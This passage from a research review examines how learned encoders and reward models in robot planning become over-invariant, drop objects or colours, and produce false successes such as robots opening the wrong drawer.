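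The table gives the share of trials in which the red ball ended within one pixel of its target, for targets four and eight steps away.

| White balls | LeWorldModel, 4 steps | With Fourier head, 4 steps | LeWorldModel, 8 steps | With Fourier head, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 92.4% | 0.0% | 62.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 81.2% | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| 6 | 1.9% | 67.2% | 0.4% | 13.0% |

After the repair, the correlation for the red ball with one white ball present rose from −0.010 to 0.431, but the correlation for the white ball fell from 0.423 to 0.325, so some trade-off remained.

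This is strong evidence that the original loss left out something the planner needed, but weaker evidence that the method is a general solution. Like PhyLatent, the method relied on true positions from a simulator, and the researchers chose in advance which objects the head should track. The gains were small in tasks where LeWorldModel already worked, from 91.2% to 95.2% on Push-T and from 66.4% to 70.0% on Cube. Zhu and colleagues also noticed that laziness began to return when they made the head slightly deeper. Perhaps a deeper head can decode a faint trace of an object, which would put less pressure on the encoder to record it clearly.

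### When little of the picture moves

*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of a JEPA dropping objects from its representation. Its benchmark, SLIM, shows a flat arena from above, with a round pusher, several small objects and two coloured zones. The pusher has to reach a zone on the easy level, and push an object into one on the medium, hard and very hard levels.

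A LeWorldModel that solved 98% of Push-T trials succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials on SLIM, across three training runs. The scenes were not too hard, since a hand-written controller with access to the true positions solved every trial on the first three levels and 28% on the last.

The encoder had lost the positions of everything that moves. Strohm and colleagues trained small nonlinear networks as probes, and these missed the pusher's position by 163 pixels on average, in a frame 512 pixels wide. Always guessing the average position gives an error of about 165. The probes did no better on the objects. As far as such probes can detect, this rules out the milder fault in which the encoder keeps the position but gives it too little weight. Losing this information also made the planner's task hopeless, because the predicted distance to the goal was almost the same whatever the pusher did.

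The researchers also devised a test that needs neither true positions nor further access to the environment:

1. Take the latent state of a recorded image.
2. Run 32 random actions through the predictor from that state.
3. Divide the variance among the 32 predicted latent states by their mean squared distance from the starting state.

This ratio is close to zero when the predictor gives nearly the same forecast for every action. It was 0.00038 for LeWorldModel on SLIM and 0.67 on Push-T. The researchers trained 28 models across different settings, and every model with a ratio below about 0.05 failed at planning. Above that threshold, success ranged from 1% to 83%, so a high ratio is only weak evidence that a model can plan.

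The same training recipe worked on Push-T but failed on SLIM, another pushing task. Under the same random actions, 0.64% of the picture changed per step on Push-T and 0.37% on SLIM. The large T-shaped block moved about 27 pixels over 25 steps, while a SLIM object moved about 1 because the small pusher rarely hit anything. Predicting that nothing will move is therefore nearly right on SLIM. Strohm and colleagues argue that ignoring the pusher and objects barely raises the prediction loss, while variety from elsewhere can satisfy SIGReg. The coloured zones are a plausible source, since they stay still within a scene but differ between scenes. Tripling SIGReg's strength or cutting it to a third did not help, with at most one success in 400 trials.

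The next experiment separated the objects' size from how much of the picture changed per step. Doubling the objects' radius quadrupled their area, which in a pixel loss would roughly quadruple the penalty for leaving them out. But the pusher still rarely hit them, the share of the picture that changed per step rose only from 0.35% to 0.36%, and the model succeeded in none of 400 trials. The researchers then kept the objects at their original size but made them lighter and freer to slide, and made the pusher larger and faster. In one version, 1.10% of the picture changed per step, and the success rate rose from 0.005 to 0.100. In another, 1.65% changed, and the success rate reached 0.530.

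Whether the representation keeps an object depends on how much the object contributes to the loss, and size is only one part of that. In a reconstruction loss, area and contrast matter. In latent prediction, the object also has to move often enough that ignoring it makes the predictions wrong. If the arm in the tray example almost never touches the red block in its training recordings, making the block bigger may not help, but adding recordings in which the arm pushes it might.

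However, the share of changing pixels doesn't determine success by itself. Push-T worked at 0.57% under its own action settings, while SLIM still mostly failed at 1.10%. The experiment also enlarged the pusher and freed the objects at the same time, so it can't show which change mattered more, and it used one training run per version. Random actions solved about 4% of the trials in the versions with more movement, far too few to account for 53%.

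### Asking the latent states which action happened

Strohm and colleagues repaired the encoder without changing the scene. They added an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains a small network *h* to work out the action from the latent states before and after it:

‖h(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖²

If the latent states don't record the pusher, *h* cannot predict which way the action moved it. The gradient of this loss therefore adjusts the encoder's weights toward recording the pusher. A second copy of the loss replaces zₜ₊₁ with the predictor's forecast. The planner doesn't use *h*.

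Average success over the four levels rose from 0.003 to 0.348. The error in the pusher's position fell from 163 to 8.5 pixels, and the error in the objects' positions fell from 168 to 15.1 pixels. On Push-T, with plans twice as long as those used in training, success rose from 53% to 83%.

Several control experiments, shown here for a single training run of each version, locate the source of the gain.

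| Version | Success on SLIM |
|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.000 |
| Inverse-dynamics loss on forecasts only | 0.010 |
| Inverse-dynamics loss on encoded images only | 0.290 |
| Both losses | 0.368 |
| Both losses, with the actions shuffled | 0.003 |
| Frozen DINOv2 encoder | 0.048 |
| Frozen DINOv2 encoder with both losses | 0.163 |

The shuffled version kept the extra network and computation but paired the latent states with the wrong actions. The gain vanished, so it had come from the information in the actions. Most of the gain also depended on the gradient reaching the encoder, since training only the predictor had almost no effect. The frozen DINOv2 encoder was no substitute, and with it the new loss could adjust only a thin layer that compresses DINOv2's output from 384 numbers to 192.

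The average of 0.348 overstates how well the repaired model handles objects, because about 70% of it comes from the easy level, where there is nothing to push and the model succeeded in 99% of trials. On the medium level it succeeded in 24%, but a policy that ignores the goal and moves in one well-chosen direction reaches 20%. The hard level gives better evidence, because the repaired model succeeded in 16% of trials and the policy that ignores the goal succeeded in none. On the very hard level the repaired model never succeeded.

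By this point the encoder was probably no longer the main obstacle, since an error of 15 pixels is well inside the 40 pixels that the pushing levels allow. When Strohm and colleagues gave the planner pictures of intermediate stages, such as the pusher in position behind the object, success rose from 27% to 62% on the medium level and from 16% to 55% on the hard level. This suggests the planner had trouble planning a long push in one go. The repair may also be fragile, because with a larger encoder and the same number of training passes, success was only 3% and the error in the objects' positions grew to 72 pixels.

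It is also somewhat surprising that the objects reappeared in the representation at all, because the pusher's movement is usually enough to identify the action. Strohm and colleagues present this as an empirical finding, not as something their loss guarantees. In the three-dot test from 2022, an inverse-dynamics loss captured the dot that the actions controlled and ignored the stationary one, the reverse of what the JEPAs had done. A block that the arm has not yet touched is like the stationary dot, and there is a proof that inverse-dynamics objectives can omit information a task needs.

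## Invariances added on purpose, and what they remove

The encoders in the previous section dropped objects because keeping them hardly lowered the loss. Engineers also add invariance on purpose, because an encoder whose output changes with every new tablecloth measures success poorly. Each method of adding it needs a rule for which differences between images to ignore. The engineer usually has to choose that rule before anyone has set a goal, so the rule can remove the red block's colour or position along with the tablecloth.

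### Matching an image with its altered copies

A common way to add invariance is augmentation, in which the engineer makes altered copies of each training image and trains the encoder to give all the copies similar latent states. *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Purushwalkam and Gupta, 2020) lists the alterations used by most successful methods of the time: crops covering 20% to 100% of the image, mirror flips, changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, conversion to grey, and blur.

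These methods use a contrastive loss, which falls as the following ratio rises:

p = exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) / [exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ)]

Here x⁺ is another altered copy of the same image, the sum runs over other images x⁻, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the ratio responds. All latent states have length 1, so the dot product of two of them is 1 if they are equal and less than 1 otherwise.

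Suppose the copies get random colours, and an encoder devotes a fifth of the latent state's squared length to colour. A red block and its blue copy match in everything else, so their dot product is 0.8. With an encoder that ignores colour, it is 1. If τ = 0.1 and there are 1,000 other images whose dot products are all 0, the ratio is e⁸/(e⁸ + 1000), or about 0.75, for the encoder that records colour and e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 1000), or about 0.96, for the one that ignores it. Training therefore pushes colour out of the latent state. Colour could still help distinguish images, but only if the recolouring leaves some trace of the original colour.

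The same reasoning applies to position. Two crops of one picture put the block in different places, and a mirror flip moves it from the left of the tray to the right. An encoder fully invariant to flips can still record that the block and the arm are on the same side, because a flip moves both. But if the arm rests in the middle of a symmetrical scene, the encoder represents "block on the left" and "block on the right" as the same goal.

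Training on crops can also make a model represent different objects similarly. In Purushwalkam and Gupta's example, one crop of an indoor scene shows a couch and another a refrigerator, and the loss rewards similar latent states for both. They attribute the success of such methods largely to ImageNet, where most pictures centre on one object and two crops usually show parts of the same thing. But with a camera above a robot's table, one crop may contain the block and another only bare tray.

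To measure the resulting invariances, they checked whether a network's most reliable units kept responding to an object while one property changed. Two contrastive networks scored 84.2 and 84.5 out of 100 when objects were partly hidden, compared with 80.9 for a network trained with labels. This fits the idea that cropping teaches a network to cope with missing parts. All three networks scored above 99 when the colour of the light changed, so training with labels can also produce that invariance. These scores cover only the ten best units for each kind of object, so other units may still record the light's colour.

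Purushwalkam and Gupta define an ideal representation as one that ignores every change that doesn't affect the task's label. By that definition, recolouring is harmless if the person wants any block on the left, but harmful if they want the red one. Experiments confirm that different augmentations work best for different tasks.

### Captions that leave out the details

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) uses a similar loss but pairs each image with its caption, training an image encoder and a text encoder together to give the two similar vectors. This favours content that people put into words, and it lets a person state a goal as a sentence. But the caption "a red block on a tray" fits a block on either side of the tray. If captions rarely mention the side, the loss does little to make the encoder record it.

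Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched two large image collections for such omissions. They looked for CLIP-blind pairs, which are pairs of images that look different but have nearly the same CLIP vector. To judge visual difference automatically, they used DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. A pair qualified if its cosine similarity was above 0.95 under CLIP and below 0.6 under DINOv2.

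For vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity of c corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2c). The two images in a CLIP-blind pair are therefore less than 0.32 apart under CLIP and more than 0.89 apart under DINOv2. If one is the goal image and success means a CLIP distance below 0.32, the other also counts as success.

The researchers inspected the pairs by hand and wrote 300 questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly. GPT-4, a language model, then helped to sort the questions into nine visual patterns:

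- orientation and direction
- presence of specific features
- state and condition
- quantity and count
- position and relation to other things
- colour and appearance
- structure and physical characteristics
- text
- viewpoint and perspective

Most of these could be part of a robot's goal. In a further test with 15 image pairs per pattern, a model had to match both images in a pair to the right descriptions. The CLIP model used in the search got 19.3% of pairs right on average, and 13.3% on each of orientation and position. Bigger models and more training data helped with only two patterns, colour and state. A model with 5 billion parameters got 66.7% on colour but still only 13.3% on orientation.

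The search picked images because one CLIP model fails on them, so these scores don't show how common such failures are in ordinary pictures. The search also misses any pair that DINOv2 encodes alike.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un2CLIP*, tried to restore the missing detail. They took an image generator that other researchers had trained to rebuild pictures from CLIP vectors and froze it. They then trained the CLIP image encoder to make the rebuilt pictures more accurate, which requires vectors with more detail. Freezing the generator also keeps the new vectors close to the old ones, so they still match the text encoder.

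The average score of the original CLIP model rose from 19.3% to 32.6%, but its score for orientation fell from 13.3% to zero. With 15 pairs per pattern, it went from two correct pairs to none, which may be chance. Even so, the result gives no evidence that the repair restored the distinction between left and right. When Li and colleagues also trained the generator, rebuilding improved slightly further but the average score dropped to 27.4%, so a vector can evidently hold more of the picture while matching its description less well.

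That result could mean that CLIP's image vectors lack the details, or that the comparison with text doesn't use them. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested this for colour. They gave CLIP simple two-object scenes and had it choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped, such as "orange square and blue triangle" against "blue square and orange triangle". On CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn shapes, it chose correctly 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

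They then trained linear probes to read each object's colour from the image vector alone. The probes were right 96% of the time on combinations of colour and shape that they had not seen in training, compared with 12% for guessing among eight colours. As a control, the researchers trained encoders to record which colours and shapes were present but not which belonged together. Probes on those encoders' image vectors were right only 66% of the time. CLIP's image vectors therefore record which object has which colour. Applying a linear transformation to the text vectors, without changing either encoder, improved the matching considerably.

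For these scenes, the problem was the comparison, not the encoder. Poor image-text scores are therefore weaker evidence that an embedding lacks information, and this includes the scores from the test with 15 pairs per pattern. The faulty comparison does not explain the CLIP-blind pairs themselves, because the search that found them compared images with images and used no text. A system that compares a camera image with a goal image makes the same kind of comparison. A probe may be able to detect the difference between the two images in a pair even though that difference barely affects the distance between their embeddings.

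### Keeping only what the agent can affect

Another rule keeps what the agent's actions influence and drops the rest. It drops the tablecloth because the arm never changes it. The inverse-dynamics loss that Strohm and colleagues used to bring back the objects in SLIM follows this rule. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) asked whether such objectives guarantee that the representation keeps enough information to act well.

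They write the objectives in terms of mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X given Y), where H is uncertainty, measured here in bits. I is therefore how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. They prove one proposition about each of three objectives, using Z for the latent state and A for the action.

| Objective | What training maximises | Sufficient for every reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward information | I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ) | Yes |
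| State-only information | I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ) | No |
| Inverse information | I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ) given Zₜ | No |

Their test of sufficiency requires that when two states share a latent state, any given action leads to the same expected future reward from both, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. An objective passes only if every representation that maximises it meets this condition.

Forward information passes because a latent state that predicts the future as well as possible, given the action, also predicts future rewards just as well as the full state does. But this state keeps everything predictable, including an unchanging tablecloth, and can drop only things like noise that is independent from one moment to the next.

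The counterexample for state-only information has four states, s₀ to s₃, and two equally likely actions. States s₀ and s₃ have the same distribution of next states, but the agent needs one action in s₀ and the other in s₃ to reach the reward in s₂. Suppose s₀ and s₃ both lead to s₁ or s₂, which both lead back to s₀ or s₃. If all four states are kept separate and are equally likely, uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits, or 1 bit when the current state is known, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Merging s₀ and s₃ lowers these uncertainties to 1.5 bits and 0.5 bits, so it loses no mutual information. But an agent that can't tell s₀ from s₃ gets only half the best possible return.

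In the counterexample for inverse information, the representation merges states s₀ and s₁. Action a₀ leads to a high reward from s₀, and a₁ does so from s₁. The merged representation still maximises the objective, because the agent's action can be inferred from the next state. But the agent can't tell s₀ from s₁ when choosing an action, so it again earns half the best return. Training the representation to predict the current reward as well doesn't help if that reward is the same in both states.

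Rakelly and colleagues found both failures in a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 random steps, froze them and then trained agents on the latent states. The inverse objective recorded the fruit's position poorly because the paddle cannot affect it, and the agent learned more slowly and ended with lower scores. In a second version, the paddle has a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit. A single action sets the gripper, so under random play its present state does not help predict its future state. The state-only encoder did not retain the gripper's state, and a decoder could identify whether it was open only at about chance level. Forward information worked in both versions. The researchers also point out that a car cannot control a traffic light, so an encoder trained with the inverse objective could leave out the light's colour.

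The positive result for forward information does not protect a JEPA such as LeWorldModel from over-invariance, although its loss has a similar aim. The proof assumes data that cover every state, perfectly accurate models and a representation that maximises the objective. On SLIM, LeWorldModel reached a low loss with latent states that left out everything that moved.

Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, study empowerment, an objective that also shapes how the agent collects its data. Empowerment measures how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. The agent practises a set of skills, and a second network uses the starting state and a later state to predict which skill the agent used. This network's forward encoder represents the starting state by what the agent can do from it, and its backward encoder represents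 the later state by how the agent could have reached it.

The analysis divides a state into three parts: one that responds to actions, one that doesn't but affects the part that does (as a gust of wind might), and one, called *e*, that does neither. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that at least one optimal set of skills ignores *e*. If the skills and encoders also carry no unnecessary information, both encoders are invariant to *e*. In three simulated environments with added noise, the representation varied at least roughly a thousand times more with the useful variables than with the noise.

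Keeping every feature relevant to control takes stronger assumptions. Bastankhah and colleagues show that in some environments even both encoders together lose some of these features. A backward encoder trained on outcomes a fixed number of steps ahead keeps them all if the relevant part of the world is deterministic and if, for any two of its configurations, the agent can reach either one from some shared starting point in that number of steps.

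Bastankhah and colleagues recommend the backward encoder for representing goals, but in their own example it gives two different situations the same latent state. A door is open or locked at random, and the agent arrives beside it by the same actions in either case, so the encoder does not distinguish the open door from the locked one. If a person showed a robot a picture of the open door, meaning "wait here until it opens", the robot would treat the goal as reached even if the door was still locked.

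The representation may lose the block's colour even when the stronger assumptions hold. An arm cannot recolour a block, and colour does not affect how the block slides, so colour belongs to *e*. The guarantee covers only rewards that do not depend on *e*. The agent can then represent the goal "any block on the left" but not "a red block on the left".

### Merging states that behave alike

Bisimulation compares states by their consequences. Two states are equivalent if they bring the same reward and lead to equivalent states with the same probabilities. Researchers turn this into a distance:

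d(z, z′) = |r(z) − r(z′)| + γ W(P(z), P(z′))

The first term is the difference in reward. In the second, W measures how far apart the distributions of next states are, and γ is a discount factor below 1. A new tablecloth changes neither term, so the distance is zero. A block's colour also adds nothing to the distance if the training reward depended only on position. Bastankhah and colleagues point out more generally that bisimulation may discard features that the reward ignores but a later task needs.

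Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, apply the idea to planning towards goal images. They add a small encoder on top of frozen features such as DINOv2's and plan with the squared distance between its latent states. Because the model has to serve tasks that nobody has specified yet, they leave out the reward term. For two latent states w and w′ with recorded actions a and a′, their bisimulation loss is

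(‖w − w′‖ − γ‖T(w, a) − T(w′, a′)‖)²

where T predicts the next latent state.

The comparison is with DINO-WM, a world model that plans directly on DINOv2 features. Toso and colleagues changed the background or added moving dots at test time, and averaged the relative drop in success over five such changes.

| Task | Model | Success, usual background | Average relative loss after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
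| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 0.80 | 21.5% |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM trained with varied backgrounds | 0.82 | 7.8% |
| PointMaze | JEPA-Bisim | 0.78 | −3.1% |
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 0.48 | 47.6% |
| Push-T | JEPA-Bisim | 0.36 | 7.8% |

The negative figure means success rose slightly. On Push-T, where both models had only 1,000 training samples, the percentages imply an average success rate of about 0.25 for DINO-WM and 0.33 for JEPA-Bisim after the changes. On the usual background, however, JEPA-Bisim did worse, succeeding in 18 of 50 trials compared with 24 of 50 for DINO-WM, though that difference could be chance.

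A lower score would also be unsurprising because the bisimulation loss can merge states. Suppose training brought this loss to zero for every pair of states, and let D be the largest distance between any two latent states. The predicted next states are also latent states, so they are at most D apart, and every current distance is then at most γD. This includes D itself, and since γ is less than 1, D must be zero and all states merge. In the full definition, differences in reward prevent this. Toso and colleagues guard against collapse by adding a term that forces the latent states to vary.

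The loss also treats all unchanging features alike. If two scenes differ only in their tablecloths and are δ apart in latent space, they are still δ apart after the arm makes the same move in both. The loss sets the target for their current distance at γδ, which is smaller than δ, so training draws the scenes together. The same happens to two scenes that differ only in the position of a block the arm isn't touching.

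The representation can retain the block's position because the model also has to predict what happens when the arm does touch the block, and because of the term that forces variation. That term exempts directions in which the background dominates. Toso and colleagues found that in PointMaze the direction with the most variation mainly carried background and layout. In another task that direction might carry an object, and the term would not protect it. Their tests changed only things that don't matter, so they measured sensitivity to distractors. Testing for over-invariance requires moving the block while keeping the background the same.

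Bisimulation may not even remove every distractor. In comparisons by Bastankhah and colleagues, it remained sensitive to noise that changed gradually over time. They attribute this to bisimulation's reliance on a forward predictor.

### Masks that miss an object

A person who knows the task can mark what matters in the picture. In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) modified the world model Dreamer so that it reconstructs only the pixels inside a mask of relevant things. The encoder still receives the full image, but recording a moving background doesn't improve the reconstruction. With perfect masks from a simulator, agents trained with driving videos in the background mostly did as well as ordinary Dreamer did without distractions.

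One exception was Cheetah Run, in which a simulated two-legged animal has to run. The mask covered its body but left out the ground. Kim and colleagues think this probably lowered the score, since running depends on contact with the ground. They chose the mask by hand, and the ground was easy to leave out because it looks like background.

Outside a simulator, a segmentation model has to draw the masks. Kim and colleagues adapted such models with one to ten marked examples, but one example was not enough to get good masks for the small objects in Reacher. If the model misses an object in some frames, the training target shows an empty space there, and the encoder learns to leave the object out.

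The remedy is to train a second output that predicts the mask from the latent state. Where this output marks a pixel as relevant and the segmentation model does not, training ignores the reconstruction error at that pixel. With masks from a single example, the average score over four training runs rose from 486 to 619 on Cheetah Run and from 415 to 597 on Reacher.

The remedy depends on segmentation errors being intermittent. The second output learns from the same masks, so if the segmentation model misses the red block in every frame, both will usually mark the block as irrelevant. Dreamer also learns to predict rewards, which gives its encoder another training signal for representing an object the mask omits. A planner that has only a goal image lacks that signal, and it can't distinguish goals that differ only in what the mask left out.

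### Robustness to small changes

Research on image classifiers offers the most direct demonstrations of over-invariance. Much of that research deals with adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier change its answer. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied the reverse, where an image's content changes but the classifier's answer stays the same. They call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example.

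The researchers built a classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image into class scores plus a remainder, which together contain everything in the image. They combined the scores from one image with the remainder from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the scores of the first across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The classifier was about as accurate as common ones, and a gradient-based version of the attack produced the same failure in a standard network, with nearly identical scores.

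Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to name the class. Once a few features are enough, the loss does not reward using the others. A system that used the network's class scores as its latent state would measure a distance of zero between some pairs of pictures that any person could tell apart.

The standard defence against ordinary adversarial examples can make over-invariance worse. It trains the classifier to give the same answer for every image within a distance ε of a training image, usually measured in pixels. In the tray example, moving the block changes 288 pixels, so an encoder that ignores any change of up to 300 pixels ignores the move, but it can still react to the new tablecloth.

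Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with mixed results. They altered digits until people read them as different numbers, then compared the classifiers' answers with the new human labels. When the attack changed only a few pixels, an undefended classifier agreed with people on 54% of the successful alterations. A classifier built to withstand changes to a few pixels agreed on 38%, but another robust classifier agreed on 58%. When the attack could change every pixel by a limited amount, the undefended classifier agreed with people on none of the images, so that test couldn't show any harm from the defences.

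Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) gave stronger evidence in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They found that the more robust a classifier was, the more often it disagreed with people on such images. Even models that resisted only very small changes did worse than undefended ones. For 87% of test digits, one model was mathematically guaranteed to give the same answer after any change of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. On digits altered within that limit, it agreed with people 60% of the time when a program had made the changes and 12% of the time when people had made them by hand. The guarantee held, but it covered some changes that had turned one digit into another.

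Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image task for which anyone had trained strongly robust classifiers, so their experiments don't measure how large the effect is on photographs. Their theoretical argument is more general. They call a distance *aligned* if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. The same reasoning applies to a goal image, because a latent distance that puts every right state closer to the goal than any wrong state already encodes which states the person counts as right.

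## How optimisation produces false successes

An over-invariant measure counts some wrong states as successes, but this does no harm until the agent ends up in one. How often that happens depends on whether optimisation pushes the agent towards those states.

When the reward doesn't depend on a feature, optimisation doesn't push that feature towards any particular value. If the encoder has erased the red block, every state with the arm in its goal pose gets the same reward, wherever the block is. The block then ends up wherever the easiest behaviour leaves it, which is usually where it started. If each time step also carries a small penalty, an arm that used to push the block occasionally will stop, because pushing takes time and adds no reward.

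Optimisation pushes an agent towards a wrong state when that state resembles the goal and earns a high reward. Suppose an arm is meant to move a red block to the left of a tray that also holds a blue block, and the encoder registers that a block is on the left but not its colour. Moving the blue block there earns the full reward. An untrained arm would seldom do this, but training makes it more common.

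### Why false positives usually do more harm

A false positive occurs when an agent is rewarded in a state that is not the goal, and a false negative occurs when it reaches the goal but gets no reward. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, argued that false positives are worse than false negatives when the goal is an image. A false positive encourages the agent to return to the wrong state. With false negatives, the agent may learn more slowly, but it can still learn the task as long as it is rewarded in other goal states.

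An experiment compared the effects of false positive and false negative rewards on a robot arm learning to bring its gripper close to a target point. In one version, some negative rewards were randomly turned positive, and in the other, some positive rewards were turned negative. The agent still learned with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance dropped sharply as the rate of false positives rose.

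False positives probably do more harm than false negatives partly because goal states are rare. If the flips are independent at every step, a false-positive or false-negative rate of *p* shrinks the average gap between goal and non-goal rewards by the same factor, 1 − *p*, and the best policy stays the same. But if the agent is at the goal in one step out of 100, a false-positive rate of 10% produces about ten false rewards for every true one, while a false-negative rate of 10% removes only one true reward in ten. Over-invariance is a more serious fault than random flips because it rewards the same wrong states every time, so the agent can learn to seek them out.

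To prevent false successes, Lin and colleagues rewarded the agent only when the current image was identical to the goal image. Two camera images almost never match exactly, so the researchers relied on goal relabelling, which treats an image the robot reached as if it had been the goal. In a simulated task of pushing a rope into a given shape, only this method and one with access to the true state learned to a reasonable accuracy. Agents rewarded by similarity in an autoencoder's latent space found states that scored well without reaching the goal. Each experiment used only two random seeds.

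Exact matching rules out false positives only when the raw image shows everything that matters.

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found the same asymmetry with vision-language rewards. Their agents followed written instructions in three games and earned extra reward when a model scored their behaviour as similar to the current instruction. Instructions that differ in one decisive word can score as similar even when they lead to very different states, as with "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill". In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent had to fetch a key, the agent also earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

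In Minigrid, a navigation game, adding one of these language rewards lowered an agent's score from 24.9 to 12.4. The same learning algorithm scored 55.5 with a reward for exploring new situations.

Huang and colleagues separated the two errors by damaging a perfect detector of intermediate goals. Removing some of its rewards did less harm than adding small one-off rewards in the wrong places, though the amounts are not directly comparable because one is a share of the rewards and the other a share of the map. Their theory treats the reward as an estimate of future success, and shows that overestimates raise the upper limit on how far the learned policy can fall short, while underestimates do not. A higher limit allows a worse policy but doesn't prove that one will result. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their long tasks with very rare rewards may overstate the harm of false positives.

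Their remedy gives a reward only once, and only when similarity exceeds a high threshold. It also gives a smaller reward for instructions that the model marks as fulfilled suspiciously often. The Minigrid score rose from 12.4 to 37.5, but the score in Crafter, a survival game, fell from 9.4 to 8.0. Like the 0.8 threshold that Guo and colleagues used, the remedy accepts more false negatives in return for fewer false positives. Neither approach can help much when a wrong state scores as high as the right one.

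### Full marks for handling the wrong object

This problem can arise when a general-purpose reward model grades a robot's attempts. In *ROBOREWARD*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to grade, from 1 to 5, how well the final state in a robot video fulfils a written instruction. Most robot recordings show successes, so the researchers created examples of failure by pairing videos with instructions the robot had not fulfilled and by cutting videos short.

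The larger of Lee and colleagues' two models, with 8 billion parameters, worked well as a reward on a real robot arm. The arm's success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With rewards given by a person, the success rates reached 75% and 90%. In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained with it.

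In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result with the smaller, 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model. They used it to train a robot to move a bowl from a dish rack to a cluttered table. RoboReward often gave 5 out of 5 when the robot handled some other object. A score of 5 also ended the attempt, so the robot was reset before it had moved the bowl, and the training reinforced whatever it had just done.

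During this training, RoboReward reported 51 successes, 45 of them false. Robometer, the reward model that Liang and colleagues built, reported 18, none of them false. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer.

In a second task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then cover the pot. The initial policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often scored this as a success. After training with RoboReward, the policy still dropped corn in various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate stayed at 20%, compared with 70% after training with Robometer.

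The counts come from live training, where each model influenced the behaviour it was grading, so they do not compare the two models on the same videos. The bowl task does show that a policy can improve a great deal even when most of the successes its reward signals are false. The policy's success rate rose from 20% to 55%, and that rate alone would not have revealed the reward's errors.

### Success and failure rising together

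*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fault in Robometer. A simulated robot is told to "open the middle drawer" of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. An unsuccessful attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, and as an "other failure" if it doesn't. Most of the other failures accomplish little.

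The researchers started from a policy trained on demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. They trained copies of it for 5,040 attempts each, varying only the reward between them, and tested every copy from the same 512 starting conditions. For the true reward, they used the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened.

| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
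|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success score | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True reward | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs increased both outcomes. The gap in wrong-object failures between Robometer and the true reward was 9.2 points (95% interval about 5 to 13), and three further runs with each reward repeated the pattern. The gap appeared at every limit the researchers tried from 5 to 50 mm, so it did not depend on the choice of 20 mm. Policies trained with Robometer moved about as far from the starting policy as those trained with the true reward, so a larger overall change in behaviour does not explain the gap.

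The published recipe adds rewards for progress until Robometer predicts success with high confidence. In a related set of drawer attempts, Robometer's success detector reported success in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes.

A second drawer layout let the researchers compare attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Over five Robometer runs, among attempts that had first failed for reasons other than choosing the wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training had mostly turned attempts that achieved little into attempts that opened a drawer, sometimes the wrong one.

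The effect also appeared on a physical robot arm. Luo and colleagues ran the policies without further training in front of a real cabinet, with 120 trials per condition.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the true reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained conditions differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures. The interval for this difference is wide, from about 4 to 25 points, but excludes zero. The rise in success under Robometer could be due to chance.

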